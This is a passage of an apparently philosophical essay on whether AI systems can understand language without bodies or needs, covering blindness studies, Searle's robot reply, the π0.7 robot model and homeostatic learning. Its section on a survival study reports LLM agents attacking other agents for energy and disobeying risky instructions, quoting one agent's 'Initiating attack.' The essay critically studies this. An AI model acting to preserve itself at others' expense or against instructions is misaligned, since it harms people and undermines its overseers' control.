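The comparison between hands and legs is the strongest part of this evidence. Many of these children spend long periods in hospital and play less with others, which Kadieva and colleagues accept could hold back their language. But these disadvantages should affect verbs for the legs as much as verbs for the hands. They more plausibly explain why the children also listed fewer animals and remembered fewer numbers and pictures.

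So moving one's hands probably affects how the brain handles words for hand actions. But a child who can't throw may still know what "throw" means. The children did respond to the words, though late, and their general vocabulary and grammar did not differ significantly from other children's. Children can also learn about throwing by watching. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* cites reports that people born without limbs, or with paralysed ones, recognise other people's actions as efficiently as anyone else. Those reports are about seeing actions, though, not understanding verbs.

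### Feelings inside the body

Enactivists care most about interoception, the sense of the body's internal state, such as a racing heart or an empty stomach. None of the experiments above tests whether people who barely notice such feelings understand "afraid" or "hungry" as others do, which would be the closest parallel to the blindness studies. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, blind and sighted people rated how strongly they associated words with interoception and five other senses, but the two groups differed in sight, not in how well they felt their own bodies. Morey and colleagues mention a 2010 experiment in which cosmetic injections of botulinum toxin affected how people processed emotional language, but the toxin weakens muscles, so the experiment is mainly about facial expressions.

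The results of a better test would also be hard to apply to machines. A person's heart can race without their noticing, and a person who rarely feels hungry still needs food. Testing people who rarely feel hungry could show whether understanding "hungry" depends on feeling hunger, but not whether it depends on needing to eat.

### From people to machines

People who are blind from birth, or who can't use their arms, can still understand most of what everyone else understands. These cases show that people can understand without one of the senses or some kinds of movement, but they don't show that a system could understand without any senses or movement at all. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) points out that blind people still have touch and hearing, which language models lack.

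Colour is the best case for the other side, because blind people know that red is more like orange than like blue, even though they can't feel or hear the similarity. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-imaging study that makes it less likely that they learned this by linking colours to other sensations, like the blind man in Locke who compared scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. When people compared colour words, the similarities between colours showed up in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related areas in blind people. Blind people therefore seem to learn how colours compare from much the same source as a text-only model. Their other senses may still help them understand what a colour is, because when they hear that it is a quality only the eyes detect, they can compare it with qualities they feel, such as roughness or warmth.

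Harnad could say that blind people can learn "red" through language because they have far more than the few hundred grounded words that a dictionary requires. But in his zebra example, a description lets someone recognise the animal, whereas no description will let a blind person recognise red by sight. If blind people nevertheless understand the word, then understanding a word doesn't always require being able to pick out what it stands for. Harnad could answer, as Chalmers would, that they understand it only in part, but they would still understand a good deal, including which colours are alike and why stop signs are all the same colour.

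These studies therefore count against the strong claim that understanding a word requires the particular sense or movement it is about. They hardly test the weaker claim that a system needs some sensory contact with the world, because every person in them had some. They also don't test the enactive claim about life and needs. Everyone studied was alive, had needs and had grown up among other people, so the studies can't show whether a system without these could understand language. An enactivist would have expected all of these people to understand it.

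GPT-4 was the only participant without a body. Its answers are evidence of how much a system can get about colour from other people's words, but they don't show whether it needed anything more to understand those words. The blind participant who said that colours grab a child's attention had once been a child whose attention adults tried to hold, whereas GPT-4 gave nearly the same reason without ever having been a child. The enactivists and their opponents started with the question of whether such a difference affects what GPT-4 meant.

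## Whether a robot body or tools would change the answer

Engineers can now connect a model that learned from text and images to cameras and a pair of arms. Some critics of the Chinese Room proposed something similar long before anyone could build it. In what Searle called the robot reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a television camera and limbs, so it can see, walk about, hammer nails and eat. Supporters of this reply accept that a computer shut in a room can't know what a hamburger is, but they think a robot could learn in much the same way a child does, by seeing and eating hamburgers.

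### Searle inside the robot

Searle first points out that anyone who thinks the robot would understand, but that the same program in a room wouldn't, has given up the claim that running the program is enough for understanding.

Searle then puts himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he returns drive the motors in the arms and legs, but he doesn't know this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the camera's signals reach him as binary digits on a ticker tape. Holding a hamburger up to the camera gives him more digits to look up in his rulebook, but he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves about only because of its wiring and its program.

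The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that running a program isn't enough, but thought Searle was wrong about the robot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied in 1980 that a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have beliefs about it. Fodor argued that connections passing through a man in the robot's head are not the right ones, so Searle had shown only that one peculiar link fails. He admitted that nobody knew which links were right. In 1991 he argued that with a man between each symbol and its effect, the room doesn't run the program at all. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms, and he seems right to reject it, since people can carry out programs by hand.

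Fodor's earlier point is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the claim that the man spoils the link. A telegraph clerk who knows no Portuguese can pass on a Portuguese message that a ship has sunk, and the message is still about the ship. Likewise, the digits on the tape could be about the hamburger whether or not the man knows it. As with the systems reply, the man's ignorance doesn't settle the separate question of whether anything in the robot understands them. Georges Rey therefore combined the robot and systems replies, partly because an isolated room can't do what a Chinese speaker who sees and acts can do.

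A person's visual cortex also receives only electrical pulses, and its nerve cells have no knowledge that the pulses started at the eye. If turning light into signals cut those signals off from the world, eyes wouldn't help people understand anything either. Searle would answer that the brain has causal powers that a program lacks. He may be right, but then his argument depends on that view of the brain, and moving the man into a robot doesn't support it.

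The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that the man would learn Chinese if he had memorised the rules and began to act among Chinese people. That is plausible for a man with his own eyes, but the robot reply concerns whether the robot understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees, and it answers "My old friend Shakey". Searle, asked the same question in English over the phone, complains about the same four walls. Nobody would hold Searle responsible if the robot smashed up Tokyo. Like Cole's questions about breakfast, these examples show only that if anyone sees and acts, it isn't Searle.

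### How a robot model works

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into commands for a robot's motors. Google's PaLM-E and RT-2, both from 2023, were forerunners. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent model from their company, Physical Intelligence, in *π0.7*.

π0.7 began as Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text and has about four billion weights. The developers added a smaller network, with 860 million weights, to produce movements. The system receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each of the robot's wrists, along with earlier images taken a second apart. It also receives the positions of the robot's joints and a text instruction such as "peel vegetables". It then produces movements for the next 50 steps, which take one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these steps before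 switching to a new set based on later images, so it updates its plan two or three times a second.

Training adjusts the weights to raise, approximately,

$$\log p(a_t, \dots, a_{t+H} \mid o_{t-T}, \dots, o_t, C)$$

where the $a$ terms are the robot's movements over the next $H$ steps, the $o$ terms are recent images and joint positions, and $C$ is the instruction and any other context. This is much like the formula for training a language model, with movements in place of the next token. Many of the movements come from people operating robots by remote control. The formula rewards the model for moving as the robot moved in the recording, and it doesn't mention whether the shirt ended up folded.

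The recordings include failures, so the developers label the recordings to show what went well or badly. A label might rate an attempt's quality from 1 to 5 or mark a stretch in which the robot dropped something. When the developers use the robot, they put "Quality: 5" and "Mistake: false" in its prompt, and it moves as robots did in the recordings with those labels. The model therefore has a standard of success, but people set that standard by watching the recordings.

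### What the robot can do

Ai and colleagues had the model π0.7 fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. They had collected no laundry data with these arms, and most of their folding data came from much lighter ones. The robot succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced operators who had never folded a shirt with those arms either. With the lighter arms, people often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. The model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms better, so it was doing more than replaying what the operators had done.

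Other tests were more directly about words. Training had included instructions like "pick up the spoon", and in the tests the researchers asked for "the object I would use to eat soup". π0.7 followed such instructions much better than the company's earlier models. This resembles Harnad's example of finding a zebra from a description. The robot data connected the word "spoon" with actual spoons, but the model had probably learned the connection between spoons and soup before it was trained on that data.

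A robot might also seem to follow instructions when it is only doing what is usual in a familiar scene. In π0.7's training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, earlier models struggled and π0.7 did considerably better. This is good evidence that the words affected what it did.

The researchers also talked the robot through tasks for which they had no robot recordings, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. A person gave an instruction at each stage, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a second model on these instructions to replace the person, and the robot did roughly as well.

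Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time on tasks it was trained on, but 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They add that with so much data it is hard to be sure which tasks are new. Appliances like the air fryer, for example, had appeared in videos of people. The company that makes π0.7 ran these tests itself.

Robots have since started to do this sort of work outside the laboratory. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) reports that a humanoid running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked metal brackets out of crates and arranged them in trays in two working car factories. DeepMind's own figure for the pilot is a 96 per cent success rate. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists a newer Google model for robots, Gemini 4 Hydrogen,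 from 17 November 2026.

A robot's failure at a task does not necessarily mean that it misunderstood the instruction. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives DeepMind's results for the previous version, which could unscrew a light bulb 92 per cent of the time but screw one in only 36 per cent of the time. That gap does not show that it understood "unscrew" better than "screw in", because screwing in a bulb requires lining up the thread first, and people who understand the words sometimes fumble that too.

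### What the body adds

A robot body gives a model's words a more direct causal connection to things. When a robot running π0.7 picks up a spoon, light from that spoon helps cause the movement. If externalists are right, "spoon" already referred to spoons because of how people have used the word, and the camera only makes the connection more direct. A body helps more with talk about particular things. Unlike a chatbot, a robot in a kitchen has a location, so it can use "here" or "the cup on my left" to pick out a particular place or cup.

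A robot body would help a model's understanding mainly by letting it check for mistakes without relying on anyone's description. A chatbot that wrongly says a jar is empty will get no correction unless someone types one. If a robot makes the same mistake and turns the jar upside down, its camera will show rice all over the table. Infobae reports DeepMind's claim that the robot in the car factories corrected gaps by itself as it filled the trays.

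This check works only if the system can tell that something has gone wrong. Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans tasks and hands the movements to another model, still does parts of this poorly. According to Innovation Post, when DeepMind tested whether it could judge how far a task had got, it chose the correct range out of five, from "0–20%" to "80–100%", 57.4 per cent of the time. It was much better at detecting when an action should end, with 91.3 per cent accuracy. π0.7's weights also stay the same while it works. It may detect the spilled rice and start to clean up, but it will be just as likely to misjudge a jar tomorrow unless its developers train it on the recording.

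People who explain content by function have a further reason to care about such training. If the judges rating a chatbot all think that Geneva is in France, they will reward it for repeating their mistake. But whether a robot has picked up a mug doesn't depend on what anyone believes, so rewarding it for actually doing so gives its internal states a clearer function of tracking where the mug is. π0.7 gets only part of this benefit. It learned from recordings of a model that had practised by trial and reward, but it also copied human operators and relied on people's labels.

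None of this gives the robot a stake in what happens. Spilled rice is a nuisance for the people who live in the house, but it doesn't make the robot worse off. The case would be different for a machine that could itself be made worse off.

### Agents that act through software

A model can also act without a robot body. A software agent can run a program, read the error message, change a line of code and run it again. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes a model that can do both kinds of action. ER 2 can call Google Search, or any function a user defines, and it can pass instructions to the model that moves the robot. In each case, it sends a request and gets something back. So anyone who thinks that controlling a robot puts ER 2 in a sensorimotor loop has to explain why calling a search engine doesn't.

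When an agent lists the files in a folder, deletes one and lists them again, its action changes what it receives, and the new list can guide what it does next. A thermostat is also in a loop like this, since the heating it switches on changes the temperature it detects. O'Regan and Noë require more than a loop for perception. They think a perceiver must also know what to expect when she moves.

A capable agent has something like this. It expects the deleted file to be missing from the second list, and may investigate if it is still there. But a small movement of the head changes a person's view only slightly, whereas one wrong letter in a command can produce an error message or wipe a disk. O'Regan and Noë also distinguish the senses by how each responds to movement. When a person turns her head, a cup she is holding moves across her field of view but feels the same in her hand. An agent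 gets its results mostly as text, and what a command does depends on conventions that differ between programs. Its skill seems closer to running an archive by post than to looking through the shelves. The agent is in a feedback loop and knows how to use it, but this is a weak reason to say that it perceives the files.

π0.7 comes closer to what O'Regan and Noë describe. In a quarter of its training examples, it also received a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues explain that its task was then to work out which movement would lead from the present view to the later one. To do this well, it has to pick up how movements change what its cameras show. One could test how flexible this skill is by turning the camera images upside down. People who wear goggles that do this are clumsy at first and gradually adapt. π0.7 would have to adapt using only the last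 few seconds of images, because its weights wouldn't change.

Enactivists also require an agent to be the source of its activity, and language models meet this condition only in part. Barandiaran and Almendros think that models in robots might learn to cope skilfully with the physical world, which would bring AI much closer to embodied theories of mind, but they considered it too early to judge. The evidence on skill since then is fairly encouraging, but it is hard to see any change in how far models are the source of what they do. An agent may take fifty steps after a single request and choose for itself which files to open, but it still started because somebody asked it to.

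Enactivists want activity that comes from the system's own needs or norms. A developer could have a timer start an agent every morning without a request, but an alarm clock also starts by itself, so acting without a prompt doesn't meet this condition. The condition depends on whether anything is at stake for the system, so longer arms or more tools would not help to meet it.

### Moving a text-trained model into a robot

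Suppose engineers take a text-only model and leave its weights alone. They train one small network to pass it signals from a camera and another to turn its output into movements. Last week it could only describe mugs, and now it can fetch one. The positions disagree about what has happened:

| Position | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | No understanding | Still none, because the camera only supplies more symbols |
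| Harnad | No grounded words | Grounded words, starting with names for things the robot can recognise and handle |
| Externalism | Words may already refer | The same reference, and a new way to refer to particular things nearby |
| Conceptual role | Part of the meaning of many words | Also the part that connects words with seeing and handling things |
| Selection that includes learning | Some states about the world, if training gave them that function | More of them, if training on movement gives further states such functions |
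| O'Regan and Noë | No perception | Perception, if the robot masters how its view changes as it moves |
| Enactivism | Nothing matters to it | Still nothing, unless the robot has to keep itself in existence |

π0.7 is not a clean version of this experiment, because it started from a model that had already learned from images, and its developers then trained it on a great deal of robot data. A better test would teach the connected model to recognise a few hundred things, including horses and stripes but not zebras, and then ask it to find the zebra in a field of animals.

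If the model succeeded at once, Harnad would say it had just gained a grounded word. A conceptual-role theorist would say it already had most of the word's meaning and had lacked only a way to apply it. Both could have predicted the result, so they would disagree about how to describe the model as it was the week before. The theorist could compare it to someone who has read a lot about durians and recognises one the first time she sees one, at a market stall. We would say she already knew what a durian was. Harnad could answer that she had been seeing, smelling and eating other fruit all her life, while the model had no such experience until it got its first few hundred words from the camera.

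The experiment could still provide evidence about understanding in the weaker sense of being able to use information. If the model needed thousands of pictures of zebras, the text would have given it little that it could use outside text. If it needed none, the text must have supplied most of what it takes to find a zebra, and it would be odd to credit all of the understanding to the camera. Neither result would change Searle's mind, because he could put a man inside this robot too. Nor would it persuade an enactivist, since the robot would be no worse off if it never found the zebra.

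## Whether artificial needs would change the answer

Engineers could give the robot something to lose, for example by letting it recharge only when it finds the zebra, so that it runs down if it keeps failing. Whether "zebra" would then mean more to the robot depends partly on whether a machine can have needs or only imitate them.

People built self-regulating machines long before language models existed. In the late 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, four linked units, each with a needle meant to stay near the middle of its range. If a needle strayed too far, a switch kept changing that unit's electrical connections at random until the needles settled. In 2000 Di Paolo used a similar idea in simulated robots that moved towards light. When a neuron in a robot's network became too active or too quiet, its connections changed. After Di Paolo swapped the signals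 from the left and right sensors, a robot would go the wrong way at first but could eventually approach the light again, much as people adapt to inverting goggles.

Nothing bad happened to the homeostat when its needles strayed out of range. *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) makes the same criticism of earlier work in general. It argues that the systems had to keep certain values in range only because their designers had labelled those values "homeostatic", and that leaving the range did not affect the machinery that regulated them.

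### Hunger as a distance

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer decides what food is worth, perhaps ten points a piece, and it is worth that whether or not the learner is hungry. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, made the reward depend on the state of the body. In their theory, each internal variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point. Drive is the distance of the variables from their set points, and reward is the fall in drive:

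$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}, \qquad r = D(H) - D(H + K)$$

Here $h_i$ is the present level of a variable, $h_i^*$ is its set point, $H$ is all the levels together and $K$ is what the animal has just taken in. The numbers $m$ and $n$ control how steeply drive rises. The table gives the reward for eating five units of food when energy is the only variable, its set point is 100 and drive is the squared distance from that set point.

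| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 225 | 175 |
| 95 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | −25 |

The same food is worth seven times as much to the hungrier animal, and eating it when full is a punishment. The sevenfold difference comes from squaring the distance. If drive were the plain distance, the food would be worth five at both 80 and 95.

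Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximizes this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points, provided it gives less weight to later rewards. An animal that weighted all rewards equally would lose 7,700 by falling from 80 to 10 and regain 7,700 by climbing back to 80, so nearly starving would not reduce its total reward.

The theory also explains how a signal can come to matter. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin modelled, animals received a cue before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days they learned to counteract the drop. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that was rewarded for staying near its set point learned the same response, and its temperature also rose too high when the cue came alone.

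This is close to the enactive idea that sugar's value lies in its relation to the bacterium, and the formula is easy to put into a machine. But the formula does not account for death. The drive is 10,000 at zero energy and keeps rising below zero, reaching 11,025 at minus five. An animal dies at zero because of something outside the formula, and a programmer who wants a machine to have the same limit has to add it.

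### A network that feeds on digits

In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that could be damaged and sense the damage. They thought such robots might have something like feelings, which would help the robots track how well they were doing and cope with change.

In their 2022 experiments, Man and colleagues trained a small network, without a robot, to recognise handwritten digits. They set the digits 0 to 4 to lower its learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the weights, and 5 to 9 to raise it. At intervals, for example after every 100 images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or refuse it. To decide, it tested two copies of itself on recent images, one at the new rate and one at the old, and kept whichever rate did better.

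The researchers then kept swapping labels, so that every image of a zero might now count as a nine. A network with a fixed learning rate did best when no labels were swapped, and the self-regulating one was only slightly worse with up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. With 500 swaps, the fixed network did little better than chance, while the self-regulating one continued to improve.

Man and colleagues credit this to the network's having "skin in the game", but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vulnerability. A higher learning rate helps when the labels keep changing, and the self-regulating network raised its rate. The controls had either a fixed rate or one that wandered at random. None of them could try a new rate and keep it if it helped, without the digits affecting the rate. In the published outline of the program, the effect of a digit also depends on the network's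 guess, not the true label. If the network misreads a 3 as an 8, its learning rate increases as it would for an 8, so the mistake only affects which new rate it tests. The danger to the network is therefore mild, and the program keeps running however badly the network performs.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives a more general design, named after the sense of the body's internal state. A machine of this kind would keep estimates of its own condition, such as its charge, temperature or uncertainty, and hold them within limits. It would adjust how it learned and explored as its uncertainty changed, and change its goals when its condition got worse. A phone that merely displays its battery level wouldn't qualify, because the level has to affect what the machine does. One way to arrange this is to subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

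$$r = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda c$$

where $c$ measures how far the machine's condition is outside its limits and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel, but the trip would overheat its motor, with a penalty of 12. If $\lambda$ is 1, the trip is worth −2 and the robot should wait. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for serious internal trouble, but a parcel worth 20 points would still send the robot out.

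The penalty is also separate from the damage. If the designer sets $\lambda$ to zero, the robot ignores its motor, which still burns out. The designer could also keep the penalty but fit a motor that can't overheat, and the robot would then protect something that is in no danger. An enactivist wants a system that regulates itself because it really could break down. Candia-Rivera doesn't claim to provide such a system, and says that artificial systems have no "existential concern or lived significance".

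### Language models that can starve

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used language models to control agents on a simulated 30-by-30 grid scattered with food. Agents used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and gained 50 from a square with food. The researchers told them in the prompt that they would die if their energy fell below zero, and that they could share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy, but didn't instruct them to survive.

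In one test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units each and no food. In another, the prompt told an agent to fetch treasure from the north, either along a safe route or across poison that would soon kill it. The table gives percentages of trials.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Obeyed when the route was safe | Obeyed when the route was poisoned |
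|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

One agent generated the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami call the results evidence of "genuine survival instincts", but say it is not yet clear whether the agents form real goals or match patterns in text.

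The results don't look much like the effect of a single drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed the other agent for its energy half the time, yet crossed the poison every time it was instructed to. There were probably only six trials of each kind, since all the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, so GPT-4o's drop from 83% to 17% would be a drop from five attacks to one. An agent that refused to cross the poison may also have reasoned that it would die before it reached the treasure, in which case it gave up nothing by turning back.

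GPT-4o attacked less when it was told, "You are a player in a simulation game." Masumori and Ikegami take the drop as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real instinct. It is reasonable to expect an agent that wanted to live to relax on learning that the danger wasn't real, just as a firefighter behaves differently in a drill. But the sentence didn't change how real the danger was, any more than calling a dog's hunger a game changes how much food it needs. The agent's energy was a number that the program wrote into the prompt, and the model would answer the next prompt equally well whatever the number was.

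A simpler explanation is that people have written a great deal about starving, sharing and killing to stay alive, and the models learned how such stories go. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to the training text. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that language models absorb human values in this way, which helps them pick out what is relevant, but have no drive to preserve themselves. When Masumori and Ikegami replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording but still told the agents that they would die, the agents behaved much the same. A stricter experiment would replace the whole story with a rule that a counter called $q$ must stay above zero. If the agents then stopped competing for $q$, that would be strong evidence that they had been responding to the words.

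### Whether a number can be a need

Someone could accept all this and still say that a better agent would have needs. On this view, a need is a variable that a system must keep within limits to continue, whether that is blood sugar, battery charge or a number in memory. We say that a cactus needs water even though it has never learned about thirst.

Enactivists reply that a number in memory isn't precarious. Froese and the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke argued in 2009 that a living thing has to keep acting to exist, whereas a robot exists whatever it does. Boden argued in 1999 that a robot can store and budget energy, but that being alive also requires using energy to build and maintain one's own body, which a simulated creature doesn't have. Heylighen says that values began with self-maintaining systems. An animal that spits out a bitter berry, for example, avoids a poison by taste instead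 of being eliminated by natural selection for eating it. He calls language models allopoietic, meaning that they produce something other than themselves, and says that their goals come from their users.

People usually object that the computer is unharmed when the number reaches zero, but a bacterium's atoms are also unharmed when it dies. Death ends the way those atoms were organised, and a defender of artificial needs can say that the agent's organisation also ends when the program deletes it. The objection is no stronger if an engineer can restore the agent from a saved copy. Laboratories keep *E. coli* in freezers for years and then revive it, and the bacterium still needs sugar when it thaws.

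In a simulation like Masumori and Ikegami's, an agent disappears at zero energy only because a rule removes it. If someone deleted that rule, the agent would carry on unimpaired with an energy of minus 50. A bacterium, by contrast, can't live without energy, because its enzymes and membrane break down unless it keeps replacing them. So the computer's memory sustains the simulated agent, rather than the agent's energy, and nothing the agent does helps to maintain that memory.

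This seems a good objection to agents of that kind, but it doesn't cover every simulation. A program that calculated a bacterium's chemistry molecule by molecule would contain no rule about dying. If the simulated sugar ran out, the simulated chemistry would make the simulated membrane fall apart. Searle would say that simulating a need doesn't create one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The defender would say that a need is more like a sum than like rain, because it consists in how a system's parts depend on one another, and the simulation reproduces those relations. They agree on what happens in the simulation, so pointing to it can't prove either of them wrong. The enactivist does have one advantage. "Precarious" was supposed to describe a system that would physically run down without its own activity, so the defender has to change that definition or find a machine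 that meets it.

A real robot comes closer to having needs. It stops when its battery runs out, even though no programmer wrote a rule telling it to. But it doesn't fall apart, and someone could recharge it a year later and put it back to work. A soft robot that had to repair its own skin before dirt got into its joints would have more to lose, and even more if it also had to replace its worn-out parts. It would depend on factories for those parts, but living things also depend on things outside themselves, as cows do on microbes. Enactivists couldn't fairly dismiss such a machine just because it was made of metal and rubber, since Thompson and Stapleton allow for autonomy without autopoiesis.

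### Whether a computer could simulate self-production

Some critics go further and say, following the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, that no program could fully capture what a cell does. A cell's enzymes wear out, so something has to replace them. If other enzymes do this, those have to be replaced too, and so on without end. Rosen thought that cells avoid this regress because the chain loops back on itself, so the cell makes every part that makes other parts. He argued that no algorithm could fully capture such a loop.

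Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, distinguish three claims that people might be making when they call life non-computable:

1. No algorithm could generate a living system's behaviour.
2. No finite set of axioms could describe the system completely.
3. Computational models might predict what the system does but fail to explain its meaning or autonomy.

Only the first would prevent a computer from simulating a bacterium in every respect. Rubin and colleagues attribute the first two to Rosen and say enactivists mainly make the third.

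Critics have attacked Rosen's proof, and in 2009 Matteo Mossio and colleagues expressed the kind of loop he described in a form a computer can handle. Rubin and colleagues answer that this counts as computable only if a computation may run forever. If every computation must finish, they say, the model runs into the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop.

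That answer isn't convincing. The software that controls a set of traffic lights never finishes either, and computers run it without difficulty. Turing's result rules out a single method for predicting what every program will do, but it doesn't stop anyone from running a particular program for as long as they like. Rubin and colleagues accept that computer scientists generally use the looser definition, and they call their own conclusions provisional. They also cite protein folding, because AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, had to learn from shapes that people had already measured. Weather forecasts need measurements too, but that doesn't show that weather can't be computed.

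Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, sides with Rosen but concedes more, accepting that programs can imitate self-producing processes, although he thinks, with Rosen, that the imitation must be incomplete. His better argument, which holds whether or not Rosen's proof works, is that software is separate from hardware. In a cell, genes specify the enzymes that copy and read them, whereas a program doesn't build the processor that runs it. Engineers keep the two separate on purpose so that one machine can run many programs. Rubin and colleagues make a similar point about the latest language models, which have memories and act repeatedly through tools. Information circulates in these loops, but the loops don't produce the chips or electricity they run on.

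So computability matters less here than it first seems. Even if Rosen was wrong and a computer could simulate every molecule of a bacterium, people would still disagree about whether the simulated bacterium needed anything. If he was right, engineers could still try to build artificial systems with chemistry instead of code. Rubin and colleagues discuss work on artificial cells made from real molecules, and Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biology laboratory.

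### Thermostats, doorstops and detectives

Even if a machine had needs, its states might not be about anything. Chocolate is bad for a dog even if the dog has no concept of poison. A theorem that Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970 doesn't fill this gap. They claimed that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it, but their proof covered only regulators that aren't needlessly complicated, and researchers have since built many simple robots that cope without any obvious model.

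Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, which it updates as signals come in. This is true whether the system regulates a room or its own body.

Take a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 21 degrees. Each minute the room warms by a degree if the heater is on and cools by a degree if it is off. The thermostat turns the heater on at 19, turns it off at 21 and leaves it alone at 20. Once this is under way, only four combinations ever occur: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. Call this set $R$. The thermostat's beliefs when it is in state $x$ are all the states of the room, $y$, that can go with it:

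$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in R \,\}$$

When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, and when it is off, that the room is at 20 or 21. If the heater is on and the next reading is 21, the heater switches off, and the thermostat's new belief allows for 21. Virgo and colleagues prove that a system's beliefs are always consistent in this way when it stays within its limits, and that they always imply that its goal is being met.

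The same theorem applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its single belief never changes, and Virgo and colleagues say there may be little point in taking that belief seriously. They put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. The theorem therefore gives a precise connection between regulating something and having a model of it, but the model may be trivial.

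The theorem also leaves the choice of goal to the observer. A thermostat's physical workings don't specify which temperatures are good, and a different observer could attribute other beliefs to it. So the theorem doesn't establish whether *E. coli* represents food or only a molecule of a certain shape, and it applies to a simulated need exactly as it does to a real one. Dennett would be content with that, since he thought attributing beliefs was always a matter of useful interpretation. Virgo and colleagues suggest that enactivists might do without the observer's choice by counting every state in which the system still exists as good. That would bring the argument back to whether the machine's existence depends on what it does.

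### Needs, feelings and words

A machine could need something without feeling the need. Man and colleagues describe feelings as the mental expression of how well the body is doing, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is probably closely connected to how living bodies regulate themselves. If they are right, a computer without needs wouldn't be conscious. But that is a claim about experience, which the enactive account of significance leaves open. Someone who thinks, like Harnad, that understanding a sentence feels like something will want to link significance to experience, but needs a separate argument for the link.

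How an artificial need would bear on meaning depends on which words it affects. Suppose engineers install a language model in a robot that has to maintain itself, and it writes "My battery is nearly flat." A chatbot could write the same sentence because people write it, but the robot's sentence would be about its own condition, and getting it wrong could leave the robot stranded. "Battery" and "socket" would then be words for things that make a difference to the robot.

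Artificial needs would make no difference to the word "Geneva", because the robot's upkeep doesn't depend on which country Geneva is in. An externalist would say that the word already referred to the city. An enactivist could answer that people care about such remote matters for the same reason as the student who thought 91 was prime, because they take part in shared practices. On that account, a battery would be only a first step, since the robot would also have to come to care about being right. The experiments so far don't suggest how a need for electricity would lead to that.
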